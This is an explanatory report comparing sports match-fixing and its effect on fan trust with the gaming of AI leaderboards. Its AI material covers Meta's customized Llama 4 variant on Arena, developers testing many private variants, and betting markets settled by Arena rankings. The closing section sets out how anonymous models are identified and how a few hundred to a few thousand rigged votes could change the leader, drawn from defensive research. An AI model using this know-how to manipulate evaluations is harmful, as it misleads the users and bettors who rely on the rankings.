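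In an article published by SBC News (2023), Krannich defends the company by arguing that sport would lose its commercial value without fair competition and that the company uses its data "for the good of sport". This is reasonable up to a point. A fixer who wins a bet takes money from a bookmaker, so Sportradar's customers have good reason to want fixers caught. Working with bookmakers also gives the company access to records that an outsider might never see, including account-level data from hundreds of operators.

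The defense is less convincing on which matches people should be able to bet on. A company that sells live scores earns more when there are more matches to bet on, and the tennis review found that some of those matches should not have been open to betting. Catching fixers doesn't remove that conflict of interest. The company also publishes the main statistics on its own success, which is awkward because it has an interest both in finding enough suspicious matches to show that its service is needed and in reassuring the public that more than 99.5% of events are clean.

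In a lawsuit reported by Front Office Sports in May 2026, investors accuse Sportradar of harming shareholders through improper business conduct overseas, including alleged ties to illegal gambling. A sports body would want to know about any such ties before relying on the company as a monitor, though the allegations don't show that its alerts are unreliable.

The tennis panel proposed requiring data companies and bookmakers to accept integrity obligations in order to receive official scores. The sport's own investigators could restrict the supply of scores where they saw a particular risk. The monitor could still look for suspicious bets, but it would no longer have the final say over which matches' scores were supplied for betting.

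## What scandals did to attendance and trust: Italian football and Taiwanese baseball

Exposing a fix can stop it from happening again, but it also shows the public that some of what they watched was rigged. Five Italian football clubs punished in 2006 drew crowds about 16% smaller over the following seasons than they otherwise would have. In Taiwan, average attendance at professional baseball more than halved after the first of six fixing scandals and took 17 years to recover. In the United States, polls show growing distrust since the recent indictments, but attendance and viewing figures show no clear damage.

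### Calciopoli and the clubs that paid for it

Calciopoli was a scandal in which Italian football club officials tried to influence referees. The officials wanted their own teams to win, so the scandal is closer to an inflated benchmark score than to point shaving.

Buraimo, Migali and Simmons (2014) report in *An analysis of consumer response to corruption* that, in the Italian scandal, referees known to favor Juventus officiated its most important games, and some came under pressure to make helpful decisions. They also describe referees in other matches giving undeserved yellow and red cards to players whose teams would soon face Juventus, so that those players would be suspended for that game.

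In July 2006 the Italian football authorities stripped Juventus, the country's best-supported club, of two league titles and sent it down to the second division. AC Milan, Fiorentina, Lazio and Reggina stayed in the top division, Serie A, but each had between 3 and 15 points deducted in the next season.

Crowds in Serie A had been shrinking since the early 1990s because of televised matches, hooliganism and poor stadiums, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame the scandal for too much. Buraimo and colleagues instead subtracted the change at unpunished clubs from the change at punished ones, a method called difference-in-differences. They used 2,292 matches from the four seasons before the punishments and four seasons after them, leaving out 2006–07 because Juventus was absent and the lost points distorted the competition. Average attendance fell from 37,503 to 31,208 at the five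 punished clubs, and from 22,462 to 21,967 at 15 others:

Effect = (31,208 − 37,503) − (21,967 − 22,462) = −5,800

That is about 15% of the punished clubs' earlier crowds. The estimate was 16% after allowing for each team's form, local rivalries and the betting odds, or 15% with Juventus excluded. At €28 a ticket, each club lost roughly €3.25 million a season. A test that dated the scandal two years earlier found no significant effect, so the punished clubs' crowds don't seem to have been shrinking already relative to other clubs'.

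The fall did not start when the public first heard about the corruption. Rumors spread after February 12, 2006, when Juventus won at Internazionale with the help of several dubious decisions. For the rest of that season, crowds at the clubs that would later face punishment grew relative to those at other clubs:

| Period | Effect on punished clubs | Effect without Juventus |
|---|---|---|
| Rumors, February to May 2006 | +21% | +19% |
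| Season of the punishments, 2006–07 | Juventus absent | −7% |
| First season afterward | −20% | −12% |
| First two seasons combined | −14% | −10% |
| First three seasons combined | −16% | −13% |
| All four seasons combined | −16% | −15% |

These percentages come from applying the researchers' conversion formula to their estimates. The researchers report a rise of only 17% during the rumors, apparently because of a conversion error.

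Buraimo and colleagues take the rise as evidence against moral disapproval as the explanation, since fans who objected to corruption should have started staying away in February. They think disillusionment with the team is more likely. The test is fairly weak, because a rumor is easy to dismiss and clubs chasing a title tend to draw well in the spring. The source of the disillusionment is also unclear, since only Juventus lost an unusual number of players. Some fans may have been protesting against the punishments. In a survey the researchers cite, two in three fans thought the case was full of errors or unfairly singled out a few clubs.

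Fans of other clubs showed no sign of avoiding the guilty teams. When a punished club visited, the estimated effect on attendance was an increase of about 1%, indistinguishable from zero. This method would miss a loss of trust that affected all clubs equally, because it subtracts the change in attendance at unpunished clubs. But average attendance across Serie A rose from 19,711 in 2006–07 to 25,570 in 2009–10, so a large and lasting loss of that kind is unlikely.

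The punishment itself did hurt innocent clubs, according to *The impact of corruption on sport demand* (2020), which asks whether a fine would have been better than relegating Juventus. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a club can sell plenty of tickets for a visit from a disgraced Juventus but loses those sales when Juventus is playing in another division.

### Six scandals in Taiwanese baseball

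Taiwan's Chinese Professional Baseball League played its first season in 1990 and was soon popular, averaging 6,878 spectators a game in 1992. Its first fixing scandal broke in 1996. By 2010, six scandals had implicated more than 100 players and coaches, according to the Taipei Times (2010). A sportswriter who had covered the league since 1991 told the paper that the stories he wrote about fixed games were "kind of a joke".

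CPBL Stats' *CPBL Annual Attendance Record (1990-2021)* makes it possible to compare average attendance in the season when each scandal broke with the season that followed:

| Scandal | That season | Next season | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 4,548 | 2,041 | −55% | A rival league started in 1997 |
| 2003 | 3,195 | 3,505 | +10% | The rival league had just merged into this one |
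| 2005 | 3,388 | 2,264 | −33% | A Taiwanese pitcher was starring in New York |
| 2007 | 2,043 | 1,922 | −6% | |
| 2008 | 1,922 | 3,743 | +95% | Two of six clubs closed and a star came home |
| 2009 | 3,743 | 2,690 | −28% | The same star left in disgrace |

Attendance fell after four of the scandals and rose after two, so fixing wasn't the only influence. The rival league and interest in US baseball also reduced crowds during the league's first two decades. King (2008), in a business thesis at National Taiwan University, found that fixing scandals affected attendance and television ratings, but that which teams were playing mattered most.

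The rise in attendance after 2008 is the hardest to reconcile with the simple view that fans stay away once they lose trust. That year the league expelled a club, the dmedia T-REX, that gangsters had taken over. The championship series began that October, as the scandal was coming to light, and drew a record 96,825 spectators, according to Baseball Reference's *2008 Taiwan Series*. Attendance nearly doubled the next season. The New York Times (2009) partly credited Tsao Chin-hui, the first Taiwanese pitcher to play in the US major leagues, who had joined the Brother Elephants.

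In October 2009 prosecutors searched Tsao's home. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that a gambling ring led by a man nicknamed "Windshield Wiper" had been paying players up to $30,000 for each game they agreed to lose. Tsao denied involvement and prosecutors never charged him, but his career in the league was over. The Elephants, Taiwan's most popular team, lost 23 members and with them half its roster, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan's field of dreams a nightmare*.

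Attendance at Elephants games fell 32% the following season, according to World Baseball, slightly more than the league's 28%. Yet *A study of the influence on team's support and watching willingness*, by 蔡 and 雷, surveyed 530 Elephants fans after the scandal and found fairly strong support for the team and a high willingness to watch it. The most likely explanation is that the survey missed people who had given up on the team. Surveys of a sport's remaining fans tend to understate the damage for the same reason.

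The China Times Eagles folded after the 1997 season, in which a fixing scandal engulfed the team, and two more clubs folded after 1999. The Chinatrust Whales disbanded in 2008, when they were also under suspicion. Their president said at a press conference that poor results had a lot to do with the decision (Taipei Times, 2008), so it would be wrong to blame every closure on fixing.

### What brought Taiwan's crowds back

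Average attendance didn't return to its 1996 level until 2013, when it jumped from 2,433 to 6,079. The league had nearly collapsed the year before, after the owner of one of its four clubs pulled out. A new owner bought the club and signed former Boston Red Sox star Manny Ramirez. The league reached a million spectators faster than in any previous season, according to the Taipei Times (2013).

Ramirez stayed only briefly, but average attendance did not fall below 5,000 again until the pandemic, and by 2025 it had reached 10,854. *Stealing the Show* (Kuo, 2026) attributes part of the later growth to cheerleaders. A South Korean cheerleader who joined one club in 2023 raised attendance by nearly 13%, similar to recent estimates of the baseball star Shohei Ohtani's effect. Other clubs copied the idea, and by 2025 each additional foreign cheerleader raised attendance by only 1.5%, too little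 to distinguish from zero for most teams.

The league had also tried to prevent more fixing, for instance by letting law enforcement officials attend games. This may have helped, but attendance stayed low for three seasons after the 2009 scandal and then rose sharply as soon as a famous player arrived. So the recovery is much better evidence that fans enjoyed the games than that they believed the games were honest.

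Fans can keep watching a sport without trusting it. GlobalPost's *In Taiwan, pro baseball is all mobbed up* describes two Elephants fans intently watching the championship on television in a Taipei sports bar. When asked whether they trusted that the games were real, both laughed nervously.

### The United States after the indictments

Baseball's attendance figures are the easiest to interpret because prosecutors charged the two Cleveland pitchers in November 2025, between seasons. Nearly 72 million people attended major league games in 2026, up from 71.4 million the year before, according to KPRC AM 950's *MLB Attendance Up For Fourth Straight Year* (2026). Front Office Sports' *MLB Season Attendance Set for Fourth Consecutive Increase* (2026) reported that, with a month to go, the league was up by 518,651 spectators. The Tampa Bay Rays alone were up by 519,372 after moving back into their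 repaired stadium, so combined attendance for the other 29 teams was almost unchanged.

Even the pitchers' own club, Cleveland, doesn't seem to have lost spectators. *'Golden age of baseball'* (Rabinowitz, 2026) reports that it reached an attendance milestone in September, while it was chasing a playoff place. Nobody has yet repeated Buraimo and colleagues' analysis of Italy for these cases, so crowds might have grown faster without the scandal, but an effect as big as Italy's would be hard to miss.

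Basketball's audience grew, too. National broadcasts of regular-season NBA games averaged 1.78 million viewers in 2025–26, up 16%, although the season opened with arrests over inside information and rigged bets. Awful Announcing (2026) attributes most of the increase to new contracts that put more games on broadcast television. In college basketball, the national tournament began two months after the point-shaving indictment and averaged 10.9 million viewers, up 7%, according to On3's *College Basketball TV Ratings* (2026). Both increases also followed a change in the ratings company Nielsen's methods that tends to raise the numbers for live sports.

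These increases are too unclear to show that fans didn't care, but they make it very unlikely that fans left in large numbers. They are also weak evidence about trust, since people will keep using something they doubt. The AI leaderboard Arena also kept growing after its controversy.

The polls look worse. Quinnipiac University's *ONE-THIRD OF AMERICANS THINK NBA PLAYERS AND COACHES ARE INVOLVED IN ILLEGAL* (2025) reports a survey of 1,013 adults taken about a week after the NBA arrests. Only about half were confident that NBA games were not influenced by players and coaches involved in illegal betting. Among NBA fans, 67% were confident, but as in Taiwan, people who had lost trust may have stopped calling themselves fans.

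Distrust also grew. In Ipsos' *Americans show increased concerns about sports betting* (2026), 56% agreed that betting lessens the integrity of the game, compared with 49% the previous November and 37% in 2023. Yet 68% said they were fans of at least one sport, the same as in 2023. An NBC News poll reported by WDBO's *POLL* found that 70% thought betting lessens integrity, so the level depends on who asks and how. The Ipsos trend is more informative because Ipsos repeated the same question.

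People's stated intentions are more mixed. Sacred Heart University (2025) surveyed 500 bettors after the NBA arrests. About 36% said they were less likely to bet on the league, but 29% said they were more likely to.

### Why crowds fell in some places and not in others

The differences between countries roughly match the number of people implicated. Taiwan's scandals involved more than 100 players and coaches in a league that never had more than seven clubs, and the whole league suffered. In Italy the guilty officials worked for a quarter of the clubs in Serie A, and only those clubs had a measurable loss. The US college indictment involved players on more than 17 teams, but that is only about 5% of Division I, and few of the teams had a national following. The Major League Baseball case involved two pitchers in a league of 30 clubs.

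The same explanation fits less well within Taiwan. An entire club was corrupt in 2008, yet attendance nearly doubled. Perhaps expelling the club convinced people that the problem was gone, or perhaps they just wanted to see Tsao pitch.

Visible punishment has a poor record of bringing fans back. In Italy, crowds at the guilty clubs fell only after the punishments and had not recovered four seasons later. In Taiwan, crowds stayed small for three more years after the 2009 scandal, despite prison sentences and lifetime bans. In *The 2009 Match-fixing Incident in Taiwan’s Professional Baseball League*, Wang and Lo (2012) describe fans marching in the street to demand government action, so at least some of them thought the league couldn't clean itself up. Punishment may still have helped Italy's innocent clubs by showing fans which clubs were guilty, so they could trust the rest.

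Whether people think the punishment is fair may matter more than how visible it is. *When push comes to shove* (Boman, Lefebvre and Urumutta Hewage, 2023) reports five experiments on misconduct in college sport. People were less willing to attend a game after misconduct by a coach than by a student athlete, because the coach's misconduct made them think worse of the university. The size of this effect depended on how fairly they thought the university had acted. The experiments measured intentions and weren't specifically about fixing, but the results fit the contrast between Italy, where club officials were to blame and many fans rejected the verdict, and Cleveland, where the culprits were two players.

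Having other baseball to watch probably made the fall in attendance worse in Taiwan. The steepest fall, in 1997, came just as a second professional league opened. The next steepest came in 2006, when Wang Chien-ming won 19 games for the New York Yankees and fans stayed up into the early hours to watch him (PRI, 2010). By 2010, Wang was injured and out of the Yankees' rotation and the rival league was long gone, but attendance still fell by 28%, so fans didn't need an alternative to stop going.

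American fans have plenty of alternatives but have mostly not switched to them. Of the bettors who told Sacred Heart University that they were less likely to bet on the NBA, 45% said they would bet more on other major US professional leagues. But someone who grew up supporting a team can't easily replace it, and 52% of the fans in the Ipsos poll gave family or upbringing as a main reason for following their sport or team. This loyalty may explain why so many people keep watching games they say they don't trust.

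## Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a second-place ranking on Arena. A different version had earned that ranking, and the version people could download came 32nd. The episode also drew attention to how many private variants developers were testing on Arena before publishing a score for just one.

### Second place, then 32nd

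Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on the first weekend of April. In a launch post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena. Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality" in the fine print of its documentation, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

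Users soon noticed that the model on Arena behaved differently from the one they had downloaded. Within days Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When Arena's ratings were adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Presentation therefore seems to explain only part of its success, unless the adjustment missed something such as a friendlier tone.

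Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. That rank probably makes the model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the gaps between scores were often small and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research group Epoch AI, places the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

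heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But users could not tell from the name that the scored model differed from the one they could download. Arena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Arena deserves some of the blame too, since it listed this model but later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available ones.

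The nearest equivalent in sport is a ringer, a stronger competitor who enters under someone else's name. The comparison is imperfect because Meta disclosed the switch, though only in the fine print.

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta. According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the post alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the later stages of training. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because services had not finished setting up the models. His denial concerned only the training on test questions, and Meta never denied entering a customized version on Arena.

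### What Yann LeCun confirmed

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

LeCun may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Despite his title, he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also had reasons to be critical, since he considers such models a dead end and was leaving to start a company with a different approach. Meta had recently put him under Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old executive whom he called inexperienced. Even so, his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about Arena.

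LeCun spoke of "benchmarks" in the plural, which suggests that the switching went beyond Arena. In the Fortune article *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) writes that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores. Neither account names the other benchmarks or gives the size of the gains. Nobody has proved the allegation about training on test questions, and LeCun's published remarks do not settle it.

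### How many variants developers were testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of April 2025, a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI on Arena, so they had an interest in showing that the leaderboard favored their rivals. But working at Cohere also let them enter their own models and study the prompts those models received from Arena.

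"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on 5,864 pairs of answers that its researchers collected from Arena between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the rankings. If an unlisted model kept replying that it was Llama, trained by Meta, the researchers counted it as one of Meta's private variants.

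*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 privately tested variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43.

These counts are estimates, because a model's output can name the wrong developer. For instance, some of Arena's own experimental systems produced answers identifying them as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. The study also covered the months just before the Llama 4 launch, so it may exaggerate how unusual Meta was. However, Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its published reply.

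Other developers had probably tested several variants at once before then. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place on Arena. OpenAI took the lead on November 20, and Google regained it the next day with another new model. Developers can't build a new model in a week, so "The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that Google was testing more than one version in parallel.

The authors could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so it is unclear whether the version of Maverick in second place was the best of Meta's 27, or how far ahead of the others it was.

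*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a second attempt could help, using Cohere's own models. The researchers submitted one small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena that the two were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

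The 17-point gap in the first result is about what chance would produce. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (as Arena was then called), gives the margins of error on the two scores as roughly 20 and 27 points either way. The practice is still open to objection, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from the luck. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, assuming similar margins of error.

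### What picking the best of ten is worth

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each one's score is its true rating plus a random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

Expected best score = true rating + c × σ

The multiplier c depends only on the number of variants. If the chance that a single score falls below some value x is F(x), the chance that all ten scores fall below x is F(x)^10. This reaches 50% when F(x) is 0.933, which puts x about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rating. The best of ten scores therefore has an even chance of overstating the true rating by at least about 1.5 standard deviations, and the average overstatement is 1.54 standard deviations.

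For evenly matched models, the paper's estimate of the error is 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

| Equal variants tested | Multiplier c | Average gain from luck, 1,200 votes each | Average gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
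| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Even 15 points can matter when, as in the 2025 sample described earlier, only 23 separate second place from seventh.

The paper's best-known figure is much larger. In a computer simulation, the authors drew the variants' scores from a bell curve centered on 1200 and found that the best of ten scored about 100 points above the average. Luck alone can't do that with a 10-point error. To gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of 100/1.54, or about 65. Random error contributes only a little of this, so the variants' true ratings must differ a lot:

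Spread in true ratings = √(65² − 10²) ≈ 64 points

On average, the winner's lead divides between real strength and luck in proportion to the squares of these two numbers, 64 and 10. About 98 of the 100 points would come from real strength and 2 from luck. A developer whose variants differed this much would mostly be finding one that voters really preferred.

LMArena correctly objected that the spread in the paper's simulation was arbitrary. An appendix to the paper also reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation. The two reported gains can't both be right, because testing more variants should not produce a smaller gain.

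Cohere's two larger models offer a rough check. Two random draws from a bell curve differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the models' 38-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 34 points. The best of ten would then score about 50 points above the average. One pair of models is very weak evidence, but a gain of 50 points seems more believable than 100.

### Learning from Arena's users

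Developers also get training material from Arena. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it. The paper estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Testing more private variants increases a developer's share, because Arena shows new models to users more often.

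Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. "The Leaderboard Illusion" tests the effect of training on such material by comparing three versions of a small Cohere model, which took 0%, 30% or 70% of their training examples from Arena. Each version answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and an OpenAI model judged its answers against those of a small Llama model.

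The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the second 42.7% and the third 49.9%, which is 112% higher than the first. Under Arena's rating formula, that improvement against the same opponent is worth about 200 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data seems to have made the model better at pleasing Arena's users but not more knowledgeable.

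LMArena reasonably objected that the experiment used fixed questions and an AI judge, so it did not measure performance in Arena's live votes. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, says that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, where the original had referred to "the arena distribution". But if even a tenth of the effect carried over to live votes, it would add about 20 points, as much as luck would add from testing 27 equally good variants with 1,200 votes each and picking the best scorer.

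### Where Arena and its critics disagree

LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger developers submitted more because they built more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

It also rejected the charge that private testing was an unstated policy, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. An academic lab that didn't know it could test multiple variants would be unlikely to do so, even if nobody had refused it permission.

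LMArena and the paper differ little on how much luck alone can raise a lab's score when it tests many variants and publishes the best result. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points. The paper's appendix gives about 18 points for identical variants, but it uses an approximation that is slightly too high, and the exact calculation gives 14.

Arena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in, but if the old votes still count, it only shrinks. A lucky gain of 15 points from 1,200 votes would shrink to about 6 points after another 2,000 votes.

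The two sides disagree mainly about variants that differ in strength. Arena argues that any sizable gain has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best one. "The Leaderboard Illusion" responds in its appendix that the advantage of testing several variants persists however many votes come in, and that developers who enter only one model don't have it. Suppose one company's variants average 1200 with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a rival enters a single model rated 1230. If the first company tests ten variants, its best will score about 1246 on average and will usually outrank the rival's model, although its typical variant is weaker.

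Arena has the better argument when the developer releases the variant that won, since users then get the model that voters preferred. Reiter compares publishing the top score to running an experiment with 1,000 random starting points and reporting only the best result. That criticism applies to the part of the gain that comes from luck, which is the smaller part if the variants differ widely. "The Leaderboard Illusion" is still right that a ranking should not depend on how many attempts each company had. A variant chosen because Arena's voters like it may also be no better at other tasks.

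Singh, Nan and colleagues still listed private testing and handpicked scores as their first finding in their slides for NeurIPS 2025.

### What Arena has changed since

The paper recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests and limit how many each developer can submit. It also recommended that developers disclose how many they had tested. Arena has adopted none of these proposals, and its rules of April 2026 set no fixed limit on the number of variants.

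Chatbot Arena has done more to address lucky scores. In 2025 it planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" label in its 2026 rules covers more models, because it applies to any model tested anonymously before release. But the rules set no fixed number of new votes for removing the label, so outsiders will find its use harder to check.

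Arena has also made it harder for developers to test one model and release another. A developer who wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. It then has two weeks to make the model public. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta's experimental Maverick would have qualified for a ranking only if Meta had also made that version public.

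*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make old ratings misleading, because the prompts change over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

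The number of variants behind each published score is the most useful missing information. Disclosing it would be a small burden on developers and would not reveal how any unreleased model performed. Readers could then roughly adjust for luck, as in the table above, but not for real differences between the variants.

### What happened to Meta

Nobody outside Meta seems to have imposed a formal penalty over the Llama 4 results. Arena publicly criticized the company and ranked the released model, but it did not announce a ban or suspension. Italy's football authorities could relegate Juventus because the club had broken its league's rules. Meta had broken no explicit rule, and AI benchmarks have no governing body. Arena also needs developers to supply the models it ranks, which gives it a reason to avoid harsh penalties.

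The consequences inside Meta were much bigger. LeCun said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". He said that Zuckerberg sidelined the entire generative AI organization and that many people left. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Kahn describes this as part of a reorganization that followed the "Llama 4 fiasco". It is hard to tell how much of the reorganization was a response to the benchmark results, because the model itself had also disappointed people.

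Meta's reputation suffered as well. When the company published strong results for its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Kahn reminded readers what it had done with Llama 4 and said the new scores still had to hold up in independent tests.

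## Rigged votes and money wagered on the Arena leaderboard

Meta had to build and submit models to influence its ranking on Arena. Anyone else can try to do so by voting, and a voter may have money at stake because people can now bet on which company will come first. Trading in these bets on one exchange, Polymarket, totaled about $143 million in the first ten months of 2026. Researchers have shown in simulations that a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes could change the leader. Whether that would be profitable depends mostly on how much Arena's defenses add to the cost.

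### How the bets are settled

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 76 cents therefore means traders put the chance at roughly 76%. Every month Polymarket lets people trade on which company will have the "best AI model" when the month ends. It defines the best model as the one in first place on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on the last day.

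The contracts use the leaderboard with "style control" off. Style control is Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, so a model can win these bets partly through presentation, as Meta's experimental Llama 4 model might have. If two companies tie on rank, the higher Arena score wins, down to the unrounded decimals. If they are still tied, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI, according to the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

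Kalshi's main Arena contract names a single model instead of a company. Its terms, *TOPMODEL*, use a version of the rank that allows for margins of error, so models too close to separate can share first place. The contract can have only one winner, so the Arena score breaks the tie. A score gap within the margin of error can therefore decide who gets paid.

Kalshi makes its year-end check at 10 a.m. on December 31, and Polymarket makes its at noon. If the leader changes in between, the two exchanges could pay out on different companies. Another Kalshi contract, *TOPAI*, requires only that a company be alone in first place at one daily check before the deadline, so even a brief lead is enough.

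Kalshi also ignores any revision that Arena makes after a contract expires. If Arena discovered and removed rigged votes a week later, the bet that relied on them would already have paid out. Kalshi can review an outcome before settling it, but it normally settles within a day.

Kalshi also takes bets on LiveBench, a benchmark whose organizers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't just memorize the answers. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays a dollar per contract on the company with the highest average coding score, and the dollar is split if companies tie. In late August Anthropic led by about two points and its contract cost nearly 60 cents, though a panel of eight forecasters put its chance at only 35%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The fifth-place model belonged to Abacus.AI, which had no contract. If a company without a contract wins, all nine contracts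 pay nothing.

Arena is easier to manipulate than LiveBench because it takes votes from the public. LiveBench has no voters, so a bettor from outside the AI companies has no obvious way to change its scores, though a developer might, for instance by training on similar questions.

### How much money changes hands

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) collected these figures from the two exchanges:

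| Month in 2026 | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google | $29.0 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $1.54 million |
| February | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.23 million |
| March | Anthropic | $16.2 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.56 million |
| April | Anthropic | $21.1 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $1.41 million |
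| May | Anthropic | $11.9 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.90 million |
| June | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.06 million |
| July | Anthropic | $8.2 million | No listed model | $1.69 million |
| August | Anthropic | $3.3 million | Claude Opus 5 Max | $0.16 million |
| September | Anthropic | $4.2 million | No listed model | $0.25 million |
| October | Google | $4.2 million | No listed model | $0.10 million |

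By November 24, that month's contracts had drawn about another $1.95 million on the two exchanges combined. Other companies have offered similar bets. In January, the brokerage Robinhood listed Google's Gemini at 97 cents in *Best AI in Jan 2026*, a contract also settled by the Arena leaderboard.

These totals exaggerate the money at risk. Volume counts every trade, so a contract that changes hands ten times adds to the total ten times. DeFi Rate's figures for Kalshi also count each contract at the full $1 it might pay, even if the buyer paid five cents.

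Polymarket's January event shows that trading volume can be misleading. About half of the $29 million was on Meituan and Mistral, two outsiders, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* It lists $7.3 million for the Mistral contract, but Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $266,000 and 517 traders. The larger figure may be the face value of the contracts and the smaller one the cash traders paid. If so, the average price was under four cents, which would be plausible for an outsider.

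The smaller figure is the better guide to what a cheat could win, because a trader can't collect more than other people are willing to stake. Some AI contracts attract almost no traders. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* rated an October contract on LiveBench's overall score as having less than $1,000 available to trade against.

### How few votes can change the leader

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so anyone who wants to help a particular model must first recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and found that a simple program could usually identify the target model from its choice of words, with more than 95% accuracy on the best prompts. A model's own developer could identify its answers even more accurately by checking them against its records.

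They then used Arena's historical votes to simulate dishonest voting. The simulated attacker voted for the target whenever the program recognized it and otherwise didn't vote. It took 696 votes to move the second-place model into first and 3,127 to move the fifth-place model there. The attacker had to submit far more prompts, about 45,000 and 206,000 respectively, because the target appeared in only a small fraction of the pairs.

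It may seem strange that 696 votes can matter on a site with more than a million. But most of those votes are about other models, and the second-place model had only about 20,000 of its own. Suppose that it had won half of them. Adding 696 straight wins would raise its share to 51.7%, and by Arena's rating formula:

Gain = 400 × log10(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ 12 points

On November 24, 2026, only 11 points separated first place from second. Newly released models are probably even easier to move up or down the leaderboard, because they have fewer votes and Arena shows them more often.

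Another method may need far fewer prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that with more than 190 models on the site, any given model appears in only about 1% of new pairs. However, Arena calculates all the ratings together, so votes between other models also affect the model being promoted. If that model has often beaten model X, for example, a vote that raises X's rating also makes those wins count for more. In simulations, Min and colleagues used this effect to improve a model's ranking with only a few hundred rigged votes.

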